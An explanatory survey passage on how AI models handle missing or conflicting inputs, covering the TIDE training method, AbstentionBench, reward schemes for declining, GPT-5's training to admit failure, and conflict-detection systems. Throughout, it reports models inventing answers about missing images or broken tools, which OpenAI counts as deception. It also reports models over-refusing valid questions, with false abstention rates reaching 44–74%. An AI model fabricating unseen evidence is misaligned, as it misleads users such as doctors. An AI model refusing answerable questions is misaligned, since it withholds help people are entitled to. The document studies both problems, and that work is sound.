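2. The model sees each of 3,000 questions four times: with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. For the correct image, it learns to give the answer. For the other three, it learns to say that the image is blank or does not show what the question asks about.

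They applied TIDE to ten open models in 15 training runs and tested each on 1,000 new questions. On the invalid images, mirage rates were 45.0% to 88.2% before training and 2.9% to 18.1% after. The method also worked on MMStar, a benchmark outside the training data, where one model's rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and its accuracy barely changed.

The following table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the researchers trained four times with different random seeds.

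| Image shown | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The four runs differed only in random seed, but their false abstention rates ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. The runs with the fewest mirages declined the most valid questions. The lowest mirage rate overall, 2.9%, came from a version of InternVL3-8B that also declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

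A developer can adjust this balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. For one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reduced false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from about 6% to 10.3%.

Simpler remedies can prevent as many mirages but lose more correct answers. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a filter based on SigLIP matched TIDE's mirage rate of 6.0% with slightly less false abstention (25.8% against 29.2%). But the TIDE-trained model answered 45.4% of the valid questions correctly, against 38.4% for the original model with the filter, because a filter can only block answers. TIDE's advantage over the filter was clearer on other models. At equal false abstention, TIDE had fewer mirages in 9 of 13 comparisons, and the filter had fewer in one. Instructing the model to abstain when unsure lowered the mirage rate to 7.0%, but the model then declined 38.0%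 of valid questions.

### How well the explanation holds up

Ahmed and colleagues prove a theorem about a training loss that should make ignoring the image a losing strategy. For each candidate image, the loss uses an *evidence advantage*:

advantage = log P(answer | question, image) − log P(answer | question, blank image)

The loss is low when the correct image has a larger advantage than the wrong images do. A model that ignores images gives every candidate the same advantage, so it can't minimize the loss.

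In practice, training with this loss hardly helped. In a preliminary study of 390 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate fell from 75.9% to 71.8% after the training. This is because the formula's term for the blank image is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out when the loss compares them. The model therefore learns which image best supports an answer, but not what to do when no image supports it.

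The first stage of TIDE uses a different loss, which compares the question and the image directly, so the theorem does not cover it. Using this stage alone on the same model raised the mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. The second stage alone did about as well as both together, with a mirage rate of 6.1% and a false abstention rate of 22.2%. The first stage, which the theorem inspired, therefore seems to contribute little to the result on this model.

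Better evidence supports the other half of the explanation, that models lack training on missing images. The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples and measured its mirage rate on each kind of invalid image.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same field | Wrong, another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% |
| Correct images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
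| Correct and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Correct images with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| All four kinds of image | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% |

More training on correct images made mirages almost universal. Training on blank images taught the model to decline only when the image was blank, and training it to refuse unanswerable questions did not teach it to decline when the image was bad. The model evidently needs training examples in which the image itself is the problem.

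A survey of five models gives weaker support to the loss argument. If models ignore images because images add little information, they should answer without one most often on questions where the image adds least. This was roughly true when comparing different kinds of question. The models were most likely to ask for the image when the question was about a document or text in a photograph, where the image raised accuracy by about 75 percentage points. But the relationship almost disappeared among questions of the same format, with correlations of −0.07 for multiple-choice questions and −0.05 for open-ended ones. This weakens the argument but does not refute it, because the gain in accuracy is only a rough measure of the information in the formula.

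Measured mirage rates also depend on the judge. On one set of invalid images, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a rate of 74% according to a judge that saw only the answers, 45% according to a judge that also saw image captions, and 39% according to human annotators. The text-only judge counts an answer as a mirage even if it correctly describes the wrong image, which probably inflates the rates that Miah and colleagues report for models without a detector. This problem matters less for Phantom-0, which has no images to describe, and the text-only judge agreed well with people on blank images. TIDE's improvement holds up when human annotators label the answers, with a rate of 12% for the trained model.

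Wrong images from the same field remain the hardest case for models, and the answers are difficult for people to judge. Two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 answers for these images, 40 of 140 for images from another field, and 13 of 140 for blank images. Most disagreements were about whether an answer was a mirage or a description of the image the model had received.

After TIDE, most of the remaining mirages involved X-rays and other images that look much alike. Another patient's X-ray may look just as suitable as the right one for a question as general as "Is there a fracture?" Training on pixels would never reveal that mix-up, but hospital software could catch it by comparing the patient's identity in the image file with the one in the medical record.

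## Recognising missing facts, files and tool results

An AI system can lack the evidence it needs for several reasons. A file may fail to upload, the user may leave out a fact, a search may return documents that don't contain the answer, or a tool may stop working. How the system should respond depends on which of these has happened.

### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | Example | What the model can notice | Good response |
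|---|---|---|---|
| The question lacks a needed fact | A dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight | Nothing, unless it works out what the answer depends on | Ask for the weight, and explain that the dose is 5 mg times the weight in kilograms |
| The retrieved documents don't contain the answer | A search for a cat's dose finds only pages about dogs | Text on the right topic that doesn't answer the question | Search again, then decline or say which part the documents cover |
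| A file did not arrive | The question mentions an X-ray, but the upload failed | A question about an image, with no image | Say that no file arrived, ask for it, and answer any part that doesn't need it |
| A tool returned an error | The hospital database does not respond to a request for a blood test | An error message | Retry, try another source, then report the failure |

The prednisone question comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer. Ordinary software can catch a missing file by counting the attachments, and a failed tool call usually leaves an error in the log. Finding a missing fact is harder because a person or model has to work out what the answer depends on.

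An assistant that asked about every gap would be tiresome. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, describes the model as filling routine gaps from context, asking when the user's answer could change the outcome, and waiting for the user before consequential decisions.

A model can also improve overall while getting worse at asking for missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. GPT-5.4 asked for much less information. It did better when the conversation already contained enough information and worse when something might be missing. The score still rose from 94.5% to 96.6% on the part of the benchmark where this pattern appeared.

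### When an answer is worth the risk

Whether to answer or decline depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much an error would cost. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, V the value of a right answer and C the cost of a wrong one, and count declining as zero. The expected value of answering is:

pV − (1 − p)C

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero, which happens when:

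p > C / (C + V)

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If an error does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. Tests that count only right answers have no penalty for errors, so the threshold is zero and the model has an incentive to guess every time.

The choice of C can reverse a comparison between two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer from parametric knowledge. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, so the threshold is 50%. Opus 5 gave 11% more right answers than Opus 4.8 but also 6% more wrong ones. If these are percentage points of all questions, Opus 5 scores 5 points higher than Opus 4.8 under this scoring, but would score 7 points lower if a wrong answer scored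 −3.

Declining is worth more than zero when it leads to a better answer later. Suppose that asking the owner for the dog's weight has a value of A, after subtracting the inconvenience. The model should then answer immediately only if:

p > (C + A) / (C + V)

With V = 1 and C = 4, the threshold is 80% when A = 0 and 90% when A = 0.5. The same calculation applies to retrying a tool.

The formula can also allow an answer when a necessary file is missing. If 90% of the patients in a clinic's X-ray queue have normal lungs, a model can answer "normal" without an X-ray and be right 90% of the time. That accuracy would pass an 80% threshold, but the doctor asked for a reading of the image. An assistant should therefore always mention a missing file, however likely its guess is to be right.

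### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones for comparison. They sorted the reasons for declining into six groups:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The model's information may be out of date.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a key detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

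Researchers created unanswerable versions of three sets of math and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. A word problem about apples might become just "How many apples are left?"

The main score is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. *Precision* is the share of abstentions that are appropriate. Abstention here includes expressing uncertainty, pointing out what is missing, and answering only part of the question. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses, matching the human labels on 88% of a sample.

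The original results cover models from 2024 and early 2025. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models their developers had started from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often made up the missing details. Some expressed doubt while reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

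The researchers suspect that training rewards push models toward definite answers, as the threshold formula would predict when errors carry no penalty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this view, finding that reasoning models often have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't.

One remedy, a system prompt describing when to abstain, raised recall with little loss of precision, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better abstention on AbstentionBench and QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions include grade-school math problems with missing information. This result fits the earlier finding that longer reasoning does not help models abstain.

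AbstentionBench gives the same credit for "I don't know" as for "Please tell me the dog's weight", although the second reply is far more useful. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to decline and then explain what is missing, and scores the explanation separately. It omits this score on older benchmarks because they lack the labels needed to judge explanations. Deleting text from a problem may also produce questions unlike those people ask. *EARS* (2026) raises this concern about artificially altered questions in general.

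A model can also achieve high recall by declining too often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question appeared once with the right answer among the options and once with that answer replaced by a wrong one.

| Model | Abstention with the right answer available |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
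| Gemini models | 6.0% to 6.4% |
| Claude models | 36.1% to 48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. Astra had the largest increase, 11.1 points, from about 63% to about 74%. Because it abstained so often even when the right answer was listed, the 74% rate alone would overstate how well it detected missing answers. Some abstentions when the right answer was listed may have been sensible, because a model can fail to recognise it.

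The differences between models were therefore much larger than the effect of removing the answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests models on questions with images, about 45% of which are unanswerable. A model counts as effective only if it does well on both the answerable and the unanswerable questions.

### Checking whether documents are sufficient

When a system searches for documents, a separate program can check whether they are sufficient before the model answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines documents as sufficient if they contain enough information to give a plausible, definite answer to the question.

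Suppose someone asks which country Ali lives in, and the only document states that Ali lives in Paris. The document is insufficient to answer the question because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, because no train runs from Texas to France.

The check doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can use it on new questions. An entailment model needs a proposed answer to test against the documents. But sufficient documents can still be wrong, so an outdated page that clearly gives Ali's old address would pass the check.

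Joren and colleagues tested automatic checks on 115 difficult examples that people had labeled. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, was right 93% of the time. An entailment model was right 82.6% of the time, even though it was also given the correct answer. Searching the documents for the words of the correct answer did almost as well, at 80.9%.

A cheaper model, FLAMe, reached 87.8%. It could not process long texts, so the researchers split them into 1,600-token pieces and counted a text as sufficient if any piece was. This shortcut would miss evidence spread across pieces, such as when one piece names Ali's employer and another gives the country where all its staff live.

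Answering only when the documents are sufficient would discard many right answers. The leading models of 2024 were right 35% to 62% of the time when the documents were insufficient. Some of those answers came from parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training. But models still gave some right answers after the researchers excluded questions they could answer without any documents. Incomplete documents can evidently help a model that learned part of the answer in training.

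Joren and colleagues therefore used a small program to decide whether the model should answer, based on both the sufficiency check and the model's confidence. This increased the share of right answers among those given by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Training a small model, Mistral 3, on sufficiency labels worked less well. It could make the model abstain more, but the model then gave fewer right answers.

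These figures are too old to describe current systems. The distinction is still useful for reporting evidence, because a system that answers when its documents are insufficient could report that part of the answer did not come from them.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit failure

For missing files and broken tools, OpenAI changed what it rewarded in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or completely impossible, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. There were three kinds:

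- **Coding tasks with an obstacle.** The task needed something unavailable, such as a network connection, or was too large to finish.
- **Broken tools.** OpenAI disabled tools such as the web browser or made them return error codes.
- **Incomplete requests.** OpenAI removed something important, such as the image that a question was about.

Under this reward, inventing an answer no longer earns more than admitting failure. OpenAI then compared GPT-5 with o3, its previous leading reasoning model. One test used CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed.

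| Test | Measure | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv without images | Deception rate | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Broken browsing tools | Deception rate | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Coding tasks | Deception rate | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| AbstentionBench | Recall (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

OpenAI calls a response deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. An invented description of a chart would count, even without any intent to mislead.

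The improvement was much larger for missing images and broken tools than on AbstentionBench, where GPT-5 still answered almost half of the questions it should have declined. This is probably because the training tasks closely resembled the image and tool tests, while AbstentionBench covers many other kinds of gap. Even for images, the training did not always work, since GPT-5 invented a tissue slide in the Phantom-0 test.

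### When the required format leaves no room to decline

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 was more willing than GPT-5.1 to answer CharXiv questions with the images removed. Some prompts had strict output requirements, and others were more lenient.

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 answered | GPT-5.2 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
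| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

A prompt might ask about a chart and end with "Only output an integer." If the chart is missing, the model can either invent a number or break the instruction to explain the problem. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritised following the format over reporting the missing input.

The strict format explains only part of the change. GPT-5.1 answered equally often under both kinds of prompt, so a strict format does not force a model to invent a number. GPT-5.2 also answered about 20 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1 when the requirements were lenient. Its results with broken browsing tools hardly changed (9.1% against 9.4%), so the problem did not extend to every kind of missing input.

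The figures of 9% for GPT-5 and 34% for GPT-5.1 don't show whether missing-image errors rose, because the August test counted responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, while the December test measured whether the model attempted an answer. OpenAI also doesn't show that the tests are otherwise the same.

Developers can reduce the conflict by specifying a format that allows the model to decline, such as "Output an integer, or MISSING if there is no chart." A program can read MISSING as easily as a number. This may not be enough, though, since Claude often named melanoma in Vohra's test when it could have left the diagnosis field empty.

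### Results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which the model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. In the results published on 3 September, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra, with both at maximum reasoning effort.

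OpenAI updated the test on 22 September. A later appendix gives failure rates of 1.6% for Astra and 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates differ by a factor of almost 50, so they should not be combined with the tenfold difference. Astra failed 2.5% to 3.3% of the time when it had simulated time limits of between four minutes and a year.

OpenAI ran the test without the instructions it normally gives models in its products to prevent such behavior, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use. The test also checks only whether the model admits that the tool is broken, so a model could pass and still give an outdated answer from memory.

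In a related test in the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic gave the model a dataset and analysis code with a planted flaw, such as missing values or code that replaced broken measurements with zero. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both flagged the problem every time. In another test, Opus 5 had to run an unfamiliar command after a teammate suggested one that would not work. It almost always read the documentation instead of guessing.

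In these tests, the model can find what it is missing by inspecting the data or reading the manual. Opus 5 was less reliable at recognising the limits of its own knowledge. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### Choosing the reward for declining

Rewarding a model for admitting failure can also teach it to give up. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a reward of 1 for a right answer, c for declining and 0 for an error. Compared with declining, a right answer gains 1 − c and an error loses c. The threshold is therefore:

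c / (c + 1 − c) = c

With c = 0.8, answering gives the model a higher expected reward than not answering only if its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. This turns the threshold formula into a training reward without requiring the model to state a probability.

Standard training methods often failed with this reward. These methods train a model by comparing several of its attempts at the same problem. Once the model declines every time, all its attempts earn the same reward, so the comparison provides no signal for changing its behavior. With c = 0.4, a model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up declining every math problem in its training set.

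Arora and colleagues instead maximize a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

The first term falls steeply as the probability of a right answer approaches zero, so training still pushes the model to solve problems. The second term penalizes errors. After this training, the same small model answered 21% of the problems correctly and declined to answer 58%.

The researchers also trained a model with 4 billion parameters to follow instructions about how cautious to be, from "always attempt an answer" (c = 0) to "avoid guessing" (c = 0.8). On problems from AIME, a difficult high school math competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of all problems, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

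The model was still too confident. It got 79.1% of the problems wrong under the boldest instruction, so it was right on at most 20.9%. It was therefore right on at most 17.8% under the most cautious instruction. No more than two-thirds of the answers it gave under the cautious instruction were right, although the reward made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 80%.

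Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.472 with c = 0.2 to 0.677 with c = 0.8. A standard version of the same model, trained to follow instructions, scored 0.590.

The method also worked for a series of actions. In Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game, a model could earn partial reward by avoiding mines without finishing the board. With c = 0.5, it hit a mine in 6.0% of games, compared with 17.0% for a model with no reward for stopping safely. It also finished more boards (77.4% compared with 67.4%), possibly because caution kept it in games it could still win. The researchers have not tested the method on coding agents or other long tasks, where developers would first have to define stopping safely.

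## Detecting inputs that contradict each other

Inputs can be complete and still contradict each other. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must answer "Can coffee help you lose weight?" from two web pages. One page recommends green coffee for weight loss, and the other reads "Of Course Not!" The pages conflict with each other, and if the model learned in training that coffee helps, the second page also conflicts with its parametric knowledge. Inputs in different modalities can conflict too, as when a clinical note describes clear lungs but the X-ray shows a white patch.

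Each of these conflicts needs its own check. Software can compare two documents directly, but to find a conflict with a model's parametric knowledge, it must first prompt the model to output what it learned in training. To compare an image with a text, a model must interpret both correctly. Sensor readings are easier to compare because a program can check numerically whether they agree.

Conflicts between documents are common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for 25% of questions, even though the questions were unambiguous.

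### Five types of conflict

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the results of a web search into five types, each with its own best response. Its public benchmark, CONFLICTS, contains 458 search queries that experts labeled by type. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of queries of each type. In the table below, the vitamin D example comes from *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The examples about universities and web design, and the last example, come from Liu and colleagues.

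| Type | Example | Right response | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One page says Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, and another says Honolulu | Answer normally | 161 |
| Complementary answers | The largest US university is Phoenix if online students count, and Central Florida if they don't | Give both and explain the difference | 115 |
| Differing opinions or findings | Designers disagree about whether infinite scrolling is good web design | Present the views neutrally | 115 |
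| Outdated information | A 2010 guideline recommends 400 units of vitamin D, and a 2020 one recommends 600 to 800 | Prefer the newer figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | Several pages say Obama wrote *Dreams From My Father*, and one says Joe Biden did | Ignore the false page | 5 |

No single rule handles all five cases. Always preferring the newest page would settle the vitamin D question, but on infinite scrolling it would favor whichever designer wrote last. Presenting both sides works for the designers' disagreement, but it would treat the claim that Biden was the author as a reasonable opinion. A majority vote would identify the right author, but it could drop one of the two universities.

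The types can also be hard to tell apart. The two vitamin D figures are complementary if one is for infants and the other is for adults, and a system that treats the infant figure as outdated would give parents the wrong dose for their baby.

Knowing the type of conflict helps a model respond well. In tests by Cattan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the expected kind of response to 65.7% of queries without the type, and to 88.0% when the prompt included the experts' label. When the model had to predict the type itself, the share rose only to 75.1%, less than half the gain it made with the experts' label.

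### How a detection pipeline works

A typical pipeline has four steps:

1. **Split the sources into claims.** The 2010 guideline becomes "Adults need 400 units of vitamin D a day", along with its other recommendations.
2. **Compare claims from different sources.** An entailment model or a language model labels each pair as agreeing, contradicting or unrelated.
3. **Classify each contradiction.** The dates on the two guidelines suggest that the older figure is outdated.
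4. **Respond.** The system reports both claims, or chooses one and gives a reason, such as "The current guideline recommends 600 to 800 units, up from 400 in 2010."

The second step takes the most computation. Five documents make 10 pairs and ten documents make 45. If two documents contain 20 claims each, comparing every claim in one with every claim in the other takes 400 checks. Many systems therefore skip the first step and compare whole documents. This is faster, but a document may contradict itself. Liu and colleagues describe a page that first says cats may be able to read human emotions and later says no evidence supports this. Their detector labeled the page as contradicting the claim that cats understand emotions, while the human label was "support".

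To choose between conflicting sources, a system needs a reason to trust one more than another. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge et al., 2025) found that giving models background information about media sources significantly improved their ability to resolve conflicting evidence.

### A system that detects and resolves conflicts

ConflictRAG compares whole documents in pairs. A small neural network receives numerical representations of two documents and the question, and estimates whether they conflict. When its confidence is below 70%, which happens for 27% of pairs, a language model decides instead. The system then sorts conflicts into three types and handles each differently:

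- If the documents date from different times, it prefers the latest and mentions the change.
- If they express opinions, it presents all of them with their sources.
- If they contradict each other on a fact, it scores each document for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. Criteria on which the documents differ most get more weight, and the document closest to an ideal score wins.

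The fact rule chose the right source in 82.7% of 200 cases, compared with 78.3% when a language model picked one. The consistency score could favor a wrong majority, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.1%.

Using the small network first saves money but loses some accuracy. It cost 2.6 cents per question and classified 90.8% of pairs correctly, while sending every pair to the language model cost 6.8 cents and reached 95.1%. Most pairs don't conflict, so these accuracies make detection look easier than it is. The system found 85.6% of the real conflicts, and 92.1% of the conflicts it reported were real. It identified the type of conflict correctly 74.3% of the time.

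On ConflictQA, a set of questions with evidence that contradicts what models learned in training, GPT-4o-mini answered 68.9% correctly with the full system. It answered 63.1% correctly when it was told in a single prompt to find and resolve the conflicts, and 49.2% with no conflict handling. The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, using a set of 500 questions. For three-quarters of these questions, they had GPT-4o add conflicts to the documents beforehand.

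| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full system | 71.4% |
| Without telling the user about conflicts | 70.1% |
| Without classifying the type | 63.5% |
| Without resolving conflicts | 58.2% |
| Without detecting conflicts | 54.8% |

Telling the user that inputs conflict hardly affects accuracy, so a developer who measures only accuracy has little reason to include it. But a user who isn't told about the conflict can't notice when the system has relied on the wrong input.

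### Classifying conflicts without a generative language model

In October 2026, Khatri and colleagues tested whether cheaper programs called *decision models* can recognize the type of a conflict. These models return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers in a single pass instead of writing text. The researchers gave 11 decision models from seven providers the same search results and definitions as two Gemini models, and compared their labels with the experts' on 406 queries.

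| System | Correct type | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 11 decision models | 50.0% to 67.0% | Free to $0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3% | $1.66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | $3.65 |

Ten of the 11 decision models did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or better, and all 11 were at least twice as fast. Gemini 3.8 Flash was significantly better than eight of them, but most of its lead disappeared when each decision model sent it only the quarter of queries on which that model was least confident. Eight of these combinations were not significantly less accurate than Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, and they cost 25% to 37% as much. The test was too small to detect differences below about five percentage points.

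Breaking the task into simpler yes-or-no questions made all 11 models worse. When asked whether all the answers could be correct, the model Jev 1.13 tended to say yes if people held different opinions, and so labeled 89 of 102 opinion conflicts as complementary answers. Removing the publication dates made no significant difference to any model, apparently because phrases like "former" or "as of" already reveal outdated pages. Changing the order of the search results changed 5% to 42% of the decision models' labels and 9% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

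A model that doesn't write text can therefore classify conflicts as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is less certain that labels of this quality improve the final answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, its own predicted labels raised the share of appropriate answers from 87.9% to 91.6%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the share went from 91.1% to 89.7%, which is not a significant change. The experts' labels improved the answers according to both judges.

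### Scoring whether an answer acknowledges conflict

Many older measures of factual support treat all the sources as one collection, so a claim passes if any document backs it. ConflictScore checks each claim in an answer against each document separately. A language model labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. Liu and colleagues then compute two numbers:

- **CS-C** is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
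- **CS-R** is the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents).

Lower is better for both. Suppose someone asks "Should we all get vaccinated?" Two documents recommend vaccination, and two describe exceptions such as severe allergies. The claim "Everyone should get vaccinated" has two documents for it and two against, so it counts as a conflict and has a ratio of 0.5. The claim "Most people should get vaccinated, but some with severe allergies should not" has a ratio of zero, because each document supports part of it and ConflictScore counts partial support as support. An answer that includes the exceptions therefore scores better.

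The two numbers can differ. A claim with nine documents supporting it and one contradicting it counts fully toward CS-C but adds only 0.1 to the sum used to calculate CS-R. A claim that every relevant document contradicts doesn't count toward CS-C, because no document supports it, so CS-C alone would not detect a plainly false claim.

The labels are fairly reliable. On 2,293 claims with known answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the claims it flagged did contain one. It did worse on contested questions, where it wrongly flagged 13 of the 79 claims without a conflict. Of the 50 errors the researchers examined, 28 came from mistakes in the datasets' own labels.

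They then asked three models to write three-paragraph reports on 100 contested topics from documents that disagreed. Some prompts also asked the model to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts, and others gave detailed rules for doing so. The table shows CS-C.

| Model | Plain prompt | Brief request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
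| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half the claims were in conflict regardless of the prompt, and detailed rules made Qwen3-32B's score worse. The way ConflictScore splits sentences into claims may partly explain these results. A model that follows the rules might write "Source A reports X, but source B reports Y." ConflictScore splits this into two claims, and each can count as one-sided even though the sentence is balanced. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation, so the table is weak evidence that asking for balance doesn't work.

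Reporting detected conflicts back to the model had a clearer effect. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% of the questions correctly using search results. A prompt that encouraged attention to the evidence raised this to 86.8%, and a second attempt with a list of the detected conflicts raised it to 89.0%. GPT-4.1 mini gained only one point, from 84.2% to 85.2%.

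ConflictScore is slow because it compares every claim with every document. Checking the 2,293 claims with Claude Haiku 4.5 took about six hours. ConflictScore also gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a medical journal.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

To find conflicts between the documents and what the model learned in training, ConflictRAG runs each question through the model twice, with and without the documents, and compares the answers. This check was correct on 81 of 100 examples. If the answers differ, the system relies on the documents.

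That rule is risky when a document is wrong. Zhang and colleagues collected 920 pairs of contradictory web documents on 81 yes-or-no health questions, each with an answer supported by scientific evidence. They asked models to answer the questions with no documents, one document from a pair, or both.

| Documents given | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | Meditron3-8B (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
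| Correct only | 97.5% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Incorrect only | 64.5% | 42.3% | 60.8% |
| Both, correct first | 94.5% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Both, incorrect first | 81.1% | 78.8% | 79.8% |

A single incorrect document cut GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy almost in half. When GPT-4o received both a correct and an incorrect document, its accuracy fell 13 points if the incorrect one came first, although the order has nothing to do with which is true. The prompt told the models to answer from the documents, so some of them may have been following instructions. It also allowed only "yes" or "no", so the models couldn't report that the documents disagreed. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures don't describe current systems.

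Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, give the model signals about a possible conflict before it answers. They train one network to recognize texts on the same subject and another to recognize texts that state the same fact. The first network should treat "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as a match, and the second should not. A third signal estimates whether the model could answer without any documents. The method reached an F1 score of 0.843 for detecting conflicts, compared with 0.712 for prompting alone. But the two networks compare the document with the question, so only the third signal concerns what the model learned in training.

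### When an image contradicts a text

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (July 2025), Hua, Yun and Pavlick paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat." They asked four open models with 7 billion parameters to report either what the image showed or what the caption said. Nearly every model did worse than when given only the input it was asked about, and most wrong answers named the object from the other input. The models differed in which input they favored. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report the image even when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL did the opposite on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, where it reported the caption correctly 98.3% of the time but the image only 34.5%.

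Hua and colleagues found that the models' activations encoded both the object in the image and the object in the caption, which probes could recover with high accuracy. Another probe detected whether the two matched, with close to 100% accuracy in the final layers. The models' answers tended to follow whichever input dominated their internal representation. The gap in prominence between the requested input and the misleading one had a 0.94 correlation with the models' accuracy.

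They also found that single attention heads affect which input the model reports. Multiplying the output of one head by ten made Qwen2.5-VL more likely to report whichever input the question asked about, and raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images from 34.5% to 44.5%. Amplifying a different head raised accuracy to 47.5% but made the model worse at reporting captions. These experiments changed the model's behavior directly, so they are stronger evidence than the probes, which show only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

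*Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, August 2025) tested whether models mention errors without being asked. The team planted seven kinds of error in math questions with pictures, such as a reference to "only four rings" when the picture shows eight. The models saw 300 questions for each kind, each with and without a hint to check for errors. The table shows how often they pointed out the error, first for all seven kinds and then for the four that the paper classes as conflicts between text and image.

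| Model | All errors, no hint | All errors, hint | Conflicts, no hint | Conflicts, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
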